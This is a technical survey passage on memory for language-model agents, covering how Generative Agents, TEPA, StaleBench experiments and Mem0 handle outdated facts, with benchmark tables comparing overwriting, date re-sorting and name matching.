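Park and colleagues ran the town for two game days and then interviewed the characters about themselves, their memories, their plans, their views of others, and how they would react to events. A hundred people each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers by believability. Four sets came from the architecture with different kinds of records available, and a crowdworker who had watched the replay wrote the fifth. Park and colleagues converted the ranks into TrueSkill ratings, a scale from video games on which higher-rated players win more often.

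| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the two lowest-ranked conditions. The test probably understates the benefit of each kind of record, because the reduced versions answered from memories that the full version had collected. But it measured only whether answers were believable, not whether they were correct. It also used the same scoring formula throughout, so it doesn't show whether adding recency and importance works better than relevance alone.

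*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the formula, with different weights, to decide what stays in a coding agent's limited context window. On eight tasks, agents using the formula repeated an average of 0.375 fewer tool calls per task than agents using a rule that drops the oldest material first, a difference that could easily be chance. Rating importance took 285 extra model calls. The study is small and counts repeated calls instead of successful repairs, so the formula may still help in other ways.

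In Smallville, the memory worked well enough for news to spread. Only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party at the start, and 13 of the 25 characters knew after two days. The errors that Park and colleagues saw came mostly from failed searches and from details that the model added:

- Rajiv had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but told the interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely.
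- Tom remembered a plan to discuss the election at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there was a party. The search had returned one record and missed the other.
- Isabella said Sam would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed.
- Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

When asked which other characters they knew, the agents completely invented only 6 of 453 answers. Current models would probably add fewer false details than GPT-3.5 did, but the architecture had no check for them. If Isabella had told a guest about the announcement, the guest's memory stream would have stored it like any other remark.

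None of these errors came from an outdated fact, perhaps because two days is too short for much to change. The characters also kept the state of rooms and objects in a tree of the places they had seen. When a character returned to a room, the program updated that part of the tree. The memory stream has no fixed place for each fact, so "The refrigerator is empty" stays in the stream after someone fills the refrigerator.

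### Recency in place of truth

Generative Agents never marks a record as outdated, so its ranking can use only recency to separate old facts from current ones. Favoring newer records is reasonable for Dana's address, but not for the peanut allergy, which is old and still true. It also fails on passing remarks. If Dana writes, "I'm living in Copenhagen this week", that record can outrank the one about Oslo long after the week is over.

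Most memory systems reduce the weight of all records at the same rate, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). *Caching for the Future* (2026) proposes a separate rate for each kind of record:

$$U = V \exp\left(-\pi\,\frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the record's current usefulness, $V$ is its starting value, $\Delta t$ is its age and $\tau$ is a time horizon. The rate $\pi$ is about 0.05 for stable knowledge and 0.9 for passing details. After one time horizon, a stable fact keeps 95% of its value and a passing detail keeps 41%.

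A language model chooses the rate when the system stores the record. If the model is unavailable, a keyword rule chooses it instead and treats words such as "today" as signs of a passing detail. "Dana moved to Oslo today" would then fade quickly, while "Dana lives in Lisbon" could count as stable knowledge. Even a correct classification doesn't solve the problem, because a home address is usually stable but still changes when someone moves.

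Importance ratings don't identify outdated facts either. *Retention Consequence in Lifecycle Memory Control* (2026) describes a test stream in which ranking by recency lost the one premise that governed later behaviour and kept six leftovers. Ranking by importance kept the premise, but also four false ones that looked important. On real facts, *StaleBench* (2026) finds that ranking by date puts the current version at the top when timestamps are clean, except for the facts that change most. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) recommends marking each old memory as active, replaced, contradicted or historical instead of relying on recency alone.

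### When memory is worse than none

An outdated record can do more harm than no record. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with a stream of 160 tasks in which an agent has to pick the right tool for each kind of task. The stream has four phases of 40 tasks: stable, slight change, full reversal and return. In the reversal, the tool that used to work stops working and another becomes correct, without announcement. A second version uses real CSV and JSON files and real software libraries, and the reversal changes the correct tool for the CSV files. They ran each version on 50 random streams. A fixed program with no language model chose the tools, so the results isolate the effect of the memory.

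| Memory method | Success in the reversal, simulated tools | Success in the reversal, real files |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only: keep every record active | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Last-write-wins: replace a record after a new success | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| No memory | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Reactive forgetting: clear the memory after failures | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA: revoke contradicted records | 95.0% | 95.0% |

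The program sometimes picks the right tool without memory, but with append-only memory it retrieves the record of the old tool and uses that tool again. Last-write-wins doesn't fix this because, in this test, it stores only successes. While the program follows the old record, it rarely succeeds with the new tool, so nothing replaces the record. This result depends on the storage rule, and a version that also learned from failures could do better.

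Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when memory does net harm. Let $\xi$ be the probability that a search returns the outdated record, $\eta$ the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the gain in accuracy from records that are still correct. Append-only memory is worse than none when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

If a search returns the old record 80% of the time and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the old record causes errors in 40% of all cases. If the correct records would raise accuracy by 30 percentage points, the agent ends up 10 points less accurate than it would be with no memory.

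For a language model, $\eta$ depends on how well the model can tell old statements from new ones. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, between 64 and 512 tokens of retrieved statements. Accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the number of tokens grew, even though the newest statement was always included. Most of the errors were on questions where the model had also received an obsolete version of that statement. Stronger models may follow old statements less often.

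TEPA's remedy is to give each record a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value. For Dana, the key might be "home city" and the value "Lisbon". The system counts how often later evidence supports the value ($s$) and how often it conflicts with it ($f$), and estimates the record's validity as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA revokes the record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because a tool that had worked ten times would have to fail 25 times before being revoked. A second rule therefore revokes a record when its recent success rate falls below 0.34. With a window of three outcomes, two failures are enough. A revoked record goes into an archive that ordinary searches skip, and it can become active again if the evidence changes back. The 5% of tasks that TEPA still failed were mostly the first few after the reversal, before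 enough contrary evidence had built up.

The benefit was smaller in a test with changing user preferences. During the reversal phase, append-only memory scored 13.8%, no memory 83.7%, and a version of TEPA that tries out new records before using them 87.2%. Having no memory worked well because feedback in the current session determined the right answer. Over all four phases, TEPA and no memory were practically tied, so in this test TEPA avoided the harm caused by append-only memory but did not make memory useful overall.

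When new facts are stated directly, simply replacing the old ones is enough. On one such task in MemoryAgentBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the answers, TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 89.0%, while append-only memory scored 58.3%. TEPA did worse than append-only memory on questions that combine several facts (4% against 8%) and on very long histories (0% against 35%), though these tests had at most 100 questions each.

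The keys in all of these tests came from fixed templates. In ordinary conversation, a program would have to work out that "Dana has moved to Oslo" and "Dana lives in Lisbon" belong under the same key. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys in the tool test, TEPA's success rate in the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%.

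## Old and new versions of a fact in one search: the StaleBench experiments

When facts lack ready-made keys like those in the TEPA tests, the store usually keeps both old and new versions, and one search can return both. *StaleBench*, a benchmark that S M Mahbub Murshed published in November 2026, measures how often this happens with real facts, how well the usual remedies work, and what a language model answers after reading the results. A remedy can improve the search results and still make the answers worse.

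### Why similarity cannot pick the current version

The question "Which city does Dana live in?" names Dana and the topic, but neither Lisbon nor Oslo. As a simplification, suppose that a statement's vector is the sum of a part $e$, for the person and the topic, and a part $v$, for the city, and that the question's vector is $e$ alone. The dot products with the two statements are then

$$e \cdot (e + v_{\text{Lisbon}}) = e \cdot e + e \cdot v_{\text{Lisbon}}$$

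$$e \cdot (e + v_{\text{Oslo}}) = e \cdot e + e \cdot v_{\text{Oslo}}$$

The term $e \cdot e$ is the same in both, so the ranking depends on how close each city's name is to the question, which has nothing to do with when Dana moved. Adding "now" to the question doesn't help much, because both statements were in the present tense when the agent stored them.

If a search ranks the versions of a fact in close to random order, the current version should come first about half the time when there are two versions, and at most a third of the time when there are three or more. In *StaleBench*, it came first 48% and 29% of the time, respectively.

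### Plain search and re-sorting by date

Murshed started from TempLAMA, a dataset of Wikidata facts that lists the years between 2010 and 2020 in which each fact was true. Of its 5,839 facts, 892 had exactly one value in every year and changed at least once. They include athletes' teams, politicians' offices and companies' owners. Murshed used 424 of these facts to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them.

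A program turns each value into a sentence from a template, such as "[name] is the head coach of [team]". Half the time it uses a paraphrase, such as "The head-coaching job at [team] belongs to [name]". The year goes into a separate field, outside the sentence. The memory system receives the sentences in date order, 995 of them for the test facts, and then gets one question about the current value of each fact. The correct answer is Wikidata's value for the last year. The main scores are shares of the questions:

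- **current@1**: the first result is the current version of the right fact.
- **stale@1**: the first result is an outdated version of the right fact.
- **contamination@5**: the top five results include both the current version and an outdated one.

If the first result is about a different fact, it counts as a miss. A system can lower its contamination@5 score by deleting the current version of a fact, so this score means little without the others.

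| Search method | current@1 | stale@1 | contamination@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.400 | 0.592 | 0.991 |
| Embedding search | 0.464 | 0.530 | 0.974 |
| Embedding search with a recency bonus | 0.784 | 0.203 | 0.936 |
| Embedding search, re-sorted by date | 0.925 | 0.049 | 0.974 |

All four methods keep every statement. Plain embedding search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. The recency bonus works like the recency term in Generative Agents. Re-sorting puts the newer of the two most similar statements first, which took a couple of lines of code and doubled current@1.

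Re-sorting found the current version for 97% of the facts with two versions, but for only 53% of the 45 facts with more than two. When a fact has more than two versions, the two most similar statements about it may both be out of date, and a longer list of candidates includes newer statements about other facts. Re-sorting also leaves the old version in the top five, where the reader has to disregard it.

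### Recognising two statements about the same fact

A system can keep the old version out of the results by overwriting or invalidating it, but first it has to recognise that the new statement is about the same fact. Murshed compared several ways of doing this when a statement arrives:

- **Similarity threshold.** The system finds the most similar stored statement and overwrites it if the cosine similarity is high enough (0.60 in the main test).
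- **Exact names.** The system has a list of the subjects' full names and looks for one of them in the statement.
- **Fuzzy names.** The system has the same list but accepts partial matches, which it scores by shared three-letter sequences. "Ebrard" has four of these (ebr, bra, rar, ard). "Marcelo Ebrard" has twelve, counting the space as a letter, and they include the same four, so the match scores 4/12 ≈ 0.33.
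- **Alias table.** The system also has a list of the short forms of every name.
- **Perfect detection.** The system uses the benchmark's own labels, which no real system has.

With full names in every sentence, overwriting by exact names scored 0.972 on current@1, nearly the same as perfect detection (0.979). The similarity threshold scored 0.859. Of its 482 overwrites, 73 replaced a record about a different fact, and 26 facts lost all their records this way. These mistakes would have been recoverable if the old records had been invalidated instead of overwritten. With perfect detection, invalidating them was exactly as accurate as overwriting but kept all 995 records instead of 468.

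A similarity threshold is no better at detecting whether a new statement merely repeats an old one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) found that, across 98 pairs of sentences, contradictions were slightly more similar to the original than restatements were (0.812 versus 0.800 on average). Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters less of a sentence than rephrasing it does, so a system that skips near-duplicates could skip the update.

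People rarely repeat a full name at every mention, so in a harder version of the test, only the first statement about a fact is certain to have the full name. Later statements use a short form where one exists, such as "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, or "Los Angeles" for the Los Angeles Rams. This changes 472 of the 995 statements, but the questions still use full names.

| Method | current@1, full names | current@1, short names |
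|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.464 | 0.111 |
| Embedding search, re-sorted by date | 0.925 | 0.737 |
| Overwrite by similarity threshold | 0.859 | 0.513 |
| Overwrite by exact names | 0.972 | 0.169 |
| Overwrite by fuzzy names | 0.968 | 0.714 |
| Overwrite with an alias table | 0.972 | 0.776 |
| Overwrite with perfect detection | 0.979 | 0.827 |

Exact matching fails because "Ebrard" is not on the list of full names, so the system stores the new statement as a separate fact. This splits 89% of the facts across several records. The question uses the full name, so it matches the oldest record best. The similarity-threshold method scores lower because much of the similarity between two statements about Ebrard came from the repeated name. Even with perfect detection, which leaves one correct record per fact, the score falls to 0.827 because an embedding search for "Marcelo Ebrard" sometimes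 misses a record that says only "Ebrard".

Murshed also tried having a language model, GLM-4.6, make the decision. For each new statement, the model received the four most similar stored statements and chose which, if any, was about the same fact. This scored 0.846 with full names and 0.459 with short ones. The right record was among the four 97% of the time with full names and 86% with short ones, but the model too often reported no match. Murshed tested only one prompt and one model, and the model had no list of names, so other set-ups may do much better. On a sample of 150 facts with full names, current@1 ranged from 0.180 for a recent release of the memory system Mem0 to 0.953 for ERASE, a research method in which a model edits the stored records. Graphiti and LangMem scored in between.

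Matching facts by name is much easier in these tests than in a real agent's memory. The 468 test facts have 467 different subjects, so recognising the subject is nearly the same as recognising the fact. Dana's store has both a city and an allergy under one name, and a system that matched by name alone would overwrite the peanut allergy with the move to Oslo. Dana's message, "I've just moved to Oslo", doesn't even contain a name. The templates in *StaleBench* leave out pronouns and other references that depend on the conversation, so its scores for name matching are probably higher than they would be in a real agent's memory.

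### Resolving names on the write path and the read path

The overwriting methods above resolve names only on the write path, when a statement arrives. The question still goes through an embedding search. But the question contains a name too, and a program can look it up in the same list, fetch the records filed under that name and put the newest first. Murshed tried this with fuzzy matching and short names:

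| Where the system resolves names | current@1 | Misses | contamination@5 | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write path only | 0.714 | 0.167 | 0.032 | 467 |
| Read path only | 0.831 | 0.045 | 0.983 | 995 |
| Both paths | 0.831 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 467 |

Name matching removes old versions from the store on the write path, and on the read path it finds records that an embedding search would miss. A system that already matches names on writes can add matching on reads with almost no extra work, since both use the same list of names.

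The list in this test was unrealistically good because it contained only the subjects of the questions. When Murshed extended it to 2,995 names, fuzzy matching on the write path went from 11 points below perfect detection to 29 points below. Matching on both paths had equalled perfect detection with the shorter list but was 20 points below it with the longer one.

Real nicknames are another problem, because comparing letters cannot connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi. In a test with short forms from Wikidata and Wikipedia, fuzzy matching on both paths scored 0.780, while an alias table scored 0.812 on the write path alone and 0.985 on both. The table covered every nickname used in the test, but few real tables would be that complete.

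### The same first result, different answers

To see how these differences affect answers, Murshed gave each method's top five results to two reader models, GLM-4.6 and Qwen2.5-14B. This test used full names so that most methods would find the right fact. Without any records, Qwen answered 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM 24.4%, so training alone supplied few of the answers.

Two of the methods form a controlled comparison between overwriting old versions of a fact and keeping them. Both look up the name in the question and put the newest record first, but one also overwrites old versions when it stores new ones. They return the same first result for all 468 questions, so they can differ only in results two to five.

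| Method | current@1 | contamination@5 | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen2.5-14B, dates shown | GLM-4.6, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.464 | 0.974 | 0.558 | 0.611 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Re-sorted by date | 0.925 | 0.974 | 0.329 | 0.677 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| Names on the read path, keep everything | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.327 | 0.684 | 0.983 | 0.957 |
| Names on both paths, overwrite | 0.989 | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

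The two methods would tie on a leaderboard based on current@1, but without dates Qwen's accuracy was 98.3% with one and 32.7% with the other. Checking whether the current version is anywhere in the top five would favour the worse method, because a store that keeps everything never loses the current version. Across all pairs of methods and both readers, current@1 ranked the methods in the wrong order in 13 of 42 comparisons, and contamination@5 did so in two.

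Re-sorting by date has the same weakness. It doubled current@1 over plain embedding search, yet Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%.

The order of the statements explains much of this. Murshed built prompts without dates that contained the current statement, either alone or with one outdated statement. Qwen answered correctly 99.1% of the time with the current statement alone, 85.0% with an outdated statement before it, and 31.4% with one after it. GLM's scores in the three cases were 98.7%, 63.7% and 59.2%, so the outdated statement reduced its accuracy almost equally in either position.

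The main test listed the best results first, which put the old version closer to the end of the prompt, where it lowered Qwen's accuracy the most. Reversing the same five re-sorted results raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.9% to 70.3%. With overwriting by exact names, reversing the list changed none of Qwen's answers, because the list contained only one version of the fact.

Showing the year beside each statement nearly eliminates the difference between the two methods. Both then scored 98.3% with Qwen, and they were 1.5 points apart with GLM. This supports the simple timestamped memory that Bao and colleagues tested. Showing dates takes far less work than same-fact detection, but it works only if the dates are correct.

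### When dates cannot be relied on

Re-sorting and showing dates both depend on the stored dates. Overwriting normally depends on the order in which statements arrive. Murshed scrambled each of these in turn and measured current@1:

| Method | Nothing scrambled | Dates scrambled | Arrival order scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, re-sorted by date | 0.925 | 0.484 | 0.925 |
| Overwrite by exact names | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.472 |
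| Overwrite only if the new statement has a later date | 0.972 | 0.488 | 0.972 |

With both scrambled, all three did about as well as plain search. Complete scrambling is unlikely in practice, but statements do arrive late. When the final version of 10% of the facts arrived before the version it replaced, the score for overwriting by exact names fell from 0.972 to 0.875, and at 25% it fell to 0.729.

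Suppose Dana tells the agent about the move to Oslo and then connects an old email account. The agent finds a message from 2023 that gives the Lisbon address and overwrites Oslo with Lisbon. The reader's prompt now contains only the wrong record, with nothing to contradict it. Neither Qwen nor GLM answered correctly on any prompt that contained only an outdated statement and showed no dates.

Comparing dates would prevent this if the agent stored the date of the message. If it stored the date on which it read the message, the Lisbon record would look newer by either measure. The reader also can't use dates that the memory system doesn't pass on. Mem0, for example, does not return the date from which a fact was valid.

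### One obsolete statement among four

Poikarayil and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they retrieved more statements. They also measured the harm from a single obsolete statement, using FactConsolidation, a task in MemoryAgentBench. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) builds this task from pairs of statements in an existing dataset, MQuAKE. Each pair contains a true statement and an invented replacement.

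The agent receives a long numbered list of facts, in which a replacement always comes after the fact it replaces. It also receives an instruction that higher numbers are newer and that the newest version counts. The list might first give Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and later Thomas Kyd, in which case the expected answer is Thomas Kyd. Single-hop questions need one fact, while multi-hop questions, such as where a given person's spouse died, need several.

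The lists range from about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, with 100 questions of each kind per length. *MoM* (2026) counts 455 statements in the shortest list and 18,332 in the longest, and finds that 55–63% of the facts change at least once in the three lengths it examined. On the longest list, BM25 with GPT-4o-mini as the reader answered 48% of the single-hop questions and 3% of the multi-hop ones. The best result Hu and colleagues report is from GPT-5-mini, which read the list directly and scored 78% and 28%. Length causes much of the difficulty. With the 6,000-token list, o4-mini answered every single-hop question, but with a 32,000-token list it answered only 61%.

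Poikarayil and colleagues removed length as a factor. From the shortest list, they took the 74 questions for which an old version existed and wrote two four-statement prompts for each. One had the newest version and three unrelated statements. In the other, the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements. Both prompts included an explanation that higher numbers replace lower ones.

| Reader | Newest version and three unrelated statements | Newest, obsolete and two unrelated statements |
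|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 33 of 74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 (100%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

The model gave the obsolete value in all 50 cases where its answer went from right to wrong. The prompts had the same number of statements and always included the newest version, so neither prompt length nor a failed search can explain the drop in accuracy.

The obsolete values had another advantage, however, because they were usually true in the real world. The invented updates made Harare the capital of France and Swedish the official language of Japan. Without any statements to read, Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected answer to none of the 74 questions about updated facts, but to 19 of the 26 questions whose facts had never changed. A model that answers "Paris" may be relying on its training instead of confusing an old record with a new one. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge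 that the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

*StaleBench* mostly avoids this problem, since both versions of its facts were true at some point and its readers had learned few of the answers in training. Outdated statements still do harm when there are no dates, but with visible years Qwen2.5-14B got at least 92% right when it read one current and one outdated statement. In FactConsolidation, Qwen2.5-7B answered incorrectly more than half the time even though the statement numbers were visible. World knowledge probably explains part of the difference, although the readers differ in size and a year may be easier to interpret than a serial number. No model learned Dana's address in training, so an agent may handle private facts better than FactConsolidation suggests.

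Splitting the reader's job into two steps also helps. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) had GPT-4o-mini list every statement that matched the question, out of ten retrieved, along with its number. Code then picked the one with the highest number. On the longest list, this raised single-hop accuracy from 61% to 82% with the same retrieved statements. With GPT-4o, accuracy reached 93%.

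Letting the model pick from its own list also gave 82%, so it could compare version numbers once it had listed the candidates. The original one-step version used a different prompt and more random sampling, which may account for some of the gain. On 45 questions about updated facts in LongMemEval, whose records are timestamped chat sessions, the two-step method answered 26 correctly and the direct method answered 29. The two-step method seems to depend on short statements with explicit version numbers.

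### Whether larger models resist outdated evidence

Qwen3-14B handled obsolete statements much better than Qwen2.5-7B, but it is newer as well as larger, so its size may not be the reason. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) compared four sizes of one generation, Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. In one scenario, the model has to book the right room for a meeting, choosing from three options. The prompt contains a calendar entry listing Room B, under a heading that marks it as current, and an old note listing Room A. Without the note, every size was right at least 98% of the time.

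Hu and Ramachandran then made the note more convincing in three steps, one of which was to make it look more recent. The table shows how often each model followed the note across 150 scenarios.

| Model size | Plain old note | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

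The larger models ignored a plain outdated note, but they followed a falsely dated one more often than the smaller models did. In a separate test of dates, the models relied on the note much more once its date was just one day later than the calendar entry's. The larger models could read the dates correctly, which is probably why false ones misled them. Averaged over changes to the note's label, source and position, a later date made the 8-billion-parameter model follow the note 56 percentage points more often, compared with 26 points for the smallest model. In the Llama family, the effect was 6 points at 1 billion parameters, 53 at 3 billion and 41 at 8 billion.

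Following the later date is not clearly a mistake. A person who found a calendar entry from Monday and a note from Tuesday might well trust the note, because someone could have changed the room. The benchmark counts this as wrong because it treats the calendar as authoritative, so the result depends partly on how clearly the prompt conveys that. Either way, an agent with a good reader needs accurate dates, since the reader will act on them.

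Hu and Ramachandran also tested a reasoning mode, which did not reduce reliance on old notes. However, they tested it only on tasks where the prompt contained no current value, so reasoning could not have found the right answer. Their largest model is also far smaller than the models behind most current agents, as is Qwen2.5-14B in *StaleBench*. Stronger models may recognise a conflict and ask the user which version is right.

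When the old and current items were unmarked, the models tested were between 37% and 49% accurate. Adding each item's source and date raised accuracy to 79% and 72% for the two smaller models and to 90% and 95% for the two larger ones. Removing the old item before the model read the prompt raised accuracy to 95% for the smallest model and 100% for the rest.

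## Mem0: a language model decides what to add, change or delete

When Murshed had a language model match new statements to old ones, the model too often found no match. Mem0, an open-source memory system that is also a commercial service, had a model both find the stored record that a new fact affected and decide whether to change or delete it. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) found that this gave better answers than plain RAG. A year later, the company stopped using the model to change or delete stored records.

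### From a message to a change in the store

The 2025 version of Mem0 processed a conversation two messages at a time, usually a message from the user and the assistant's reply.

1. A language model reads the two messages, the ten before them and a summary of the conversation so far. It lists candidate facts from the two new messages.
2. For each candidate, an embedding search finds the ten most similar records in the store.
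3. The model compares the candidate with those records and picks one of four operations.

The operations are:

- **ADD** stores the candidate as a new record.
- **UPDATE** replaces a related record with the candidate, if the candidate contains more information.
- **DELETE** removes a record that the candidate contradicts.
- **NOOP** (no operation) changes nothing.

Suppose Dana's store holds record 1, "Dana lives in Lisbon", and record 2, "Dana is allergic to peanuts". Dana writes, "I've just moved to Oslo for a job at a museum. It turns out I'm allergic to hazelnuts too." The model extracts three facts, and the paper's pseudocode would process them like this:

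| Candidate fact | Operation | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dana works at a museum | ADD | 1. Lisbon; 2. peanuts; 3. museum |
| Dana is allergic to peanuts and hazelnuts | UPDATE record 2 | 1. Lisbon; 2. peanuts and hazelnuts; 3. museum |
| Dana has moved to Oslo | DELETE record 1 | 2. peanuts and hazelnuts; 3. museum |

The final store contains no city, because DELETE removes the contradicted record without storing the fact that contradicted it. The model can avoid this by choosing UPDATE, which overwrites Lisbon with Oslo. Release 0.1.118 of Mem0 chose UPDATE in a small trial in *StaleBench*. Murshed told it that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and then that he rides for TotalEnergies. Mem0 made one ADD and one UPDATE, leaving only TotalEnergies in the store.

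The condition on UPDATE can also preserve an outdated record. If record 1 had been "Dana lives in Lisbon, near the river, with two cats", it would contain more information than "Dana has moved to Oslo", so the pseudocode would keep the Lisbon record.

The model can also merge facts that don't belong together. Suppose the store holds "Dana lives in Oslo", and Dana writes, "My brother has moved to a flat by the harbour in Bergen." If the model treats this as more detail about Dana's home, UPDATE replaces Dana's city with the brother's, and the correct city is lost. The model can miss a merge too. Suppose the store still has Dana living in Lisbon, and a forwarded email gives an Oslo address for "D. Reis". The model may fail to match the name to Dana and choose ADD, which leaves the correct Oslo record in the store alongside the old Lisbon one.

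### The comparison on LoCoMo

Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations that Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, in which two people talk about their lives over many sessions. A conversation has about 600 turns and 26,000 tokens, and comes with about 200 questions. Single-hop questions can be answered from one statement, multi-hop questions combine several sessions, temporal questions concern dates and the order of events, and open-domain questions also require outside knowledge. Chhikara and colleagues left out a fifth category, which contains questions that can't be answered from the conversation. LoCoMo has no category for facts that change, so it doesn't directly test whether UPDATE and DELETE keep a store current.

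A language model judged the answers. For RAG, the table gives the best of the 14 versions that Chhikara and colleagues tried. The token counts cover the text retrieved for each question.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Median time | Time at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, two chunks of 256 tokens | 61.0% | 512 | 0.80 s | 1.91 s |
| Mem0 | 66.9% | 1,764 | 0.71 s | 1.44 s |
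| Mem0 with a graph of people and things | 68.4% | 3,616 | 1.09 s | 2.59 s |
| Full conversation | 72.9% | 26,031 | 9.87 s | 17.12 s |

Mem0 scored about six points above RAG and six points below the full conversation, with 7% of the full conversation's tokens. But the test limited how much text RAG could use. Chhikara and colleagues never retrieved more than two chunks, arguing that three would cover the whole conversation. That is roughly true of their largest chunks, which had 8,192 tokens, but two chunks of 256 tokens cover only 2% of a conversation. Going from one 256-token chunk to two raised accuracy from 50.2% to 61.0%, so a third and fourth would probably have helped too. The plain retrieval system of Bao and colleagues passed 15 chunks of this size to the reader.

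The judge was also lenient, as it was instructed to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". A test of updating would need a stricter rule, because under this one "Lisbon" could arguably pass when the right answer is Oslo.

In *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, Jiang and colleagues point out that a LoCoMo conversation fits easily into a current model's context window. They suggest reporting the memory system's score minus the score with the full conversation. For Mem0 this is 66.9 − 72.9 = −6.0 points, so its possible advantages on LoCoMo are speed and cost. The speed advantage depends on the set-up, since Jiang and colleagues measured only 1.73 seconds per answer for full-context reading. The table's token counts also omit the model calls that built the store.

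### Two releases and changed facts

*StaleBench* tests updating directly. Its trial of deployed systems used 150 of the Wikidata facts, which arrived as 329 statements. Qwen2.5-14B made Mem0's decisions and answered the questions, without seeing any dates. Release 0.1.118, which followed the 2025 design, made 269 additions, 149 updates and 31 deletions, and ended with 238 records. Release 2.0.11 made 857 additions and no updates or deletions. It stored more records than there were statements because it split many statements into several memories.

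Release 2.0.11 still contained the instructions for choosing between operations, but Murshed found that the code for storing memories did not use them. A program could still change a record with an explicit request. In the Peter Sagan trial, this release kept both teams and ranked the old one first.

Scoring these systems is difficult because they rewrite what they store. Murshed first labeled each statement and counted a returned memory as current if the system had last written it in response to a current statement. For a second score, Murshed ignored the labels and checked whether the memory's text stated the current value.

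| System | Current version first, by label | Current version first, by text | Correct answers | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding search | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.573 | 0.427 |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | 0.913 | 0.573 | 0.720 | 0.500 |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | 0.180 | 0.480 | 0.627 | 0.580 |

After the update decision was removed, the score fell from 0.573 to 0.480 when memories were judged by their text, and from 0.913 to 0.180 when they were judged by their labels. In release 0.1.118, an UPDATE often changed a memory's label without rewriting its text, so a memory with the current label still named the old team. In release 2.0.11, 62% of the returned memories were labelled with a different subject from the one in their text, which makes the score of 0.180 meaningless. The answers are the best basis for comparing the two releases. The older release did better with full names,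 and the newer one did better with short names.

Murshed also measured the effect of the update decision alone by giving the reader only the oldest memory about each subject from each set of search results. If the system had already removed the outdated versions, the oldest one left should be current. Qwen answered 35.3% of the questions correctly with release 0.1.118, but 0.7% with release 2.0.11 and with plain search. The update decision in release 0.1.118 had therefore removed every outdated version for about a third of the facts.

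Keeping only the newest memory about each subject gave 90.0% with release 0.1.118 and 99.3% with release 2.0.11. Release 2.0.11 did better because it never updated memories and so had never lost a current fact. However, this test favours it because the statements arrived in the right order and nearly every subject had only one fact.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Mem0's standard instructions are to extract facts about the user. GLM-4.6 followed them strictly and extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements, which were about other people. With instructions that allowed facts about anyone, it rewrote the text properly during updates in release 0.1.118 and scored 0.793 both by label and by text.

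### Why Mem0 stopped updating

Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Comparing each candidate with the stored records was slow, and it was also "where context got destroyed", because overwriting and deleting sometimes removed details the agent needed later. Its example is a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. If the agent overwrites New York instead of keeping both facts, it won't know what the user means by "your old neighborhood".

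The new version makes one model call and only adds facts. Mem0's *Platform* migration guide gives the median extraction time as about one second, down from two. Searches now combine embeddings, keywords and the names of people and things, and this ranking has to put the current fact above outdated ones. Mem0 describes a "memory decay" feature that moves recently accessed memories up the ranking. As in Generative Agents, this could also raise an outdated record that the agent keeps using.

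| Benchmark | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 71.4 | 92.5 |
| LongMemEval | 67.8 | 94.4 |
| LongMemEval, updated facts only | 79.5 | 93.6 |

The 14-point gain on updated facts is good evidence that a store can answer questions about changed facts without overwriting anything. It doesn't show that removing UPDATE and DELETE caused the gain, because the search method changed at the same time. In *Memory in the LLM Era*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that most studies report overall scores and rarely test the parts of a system separately.

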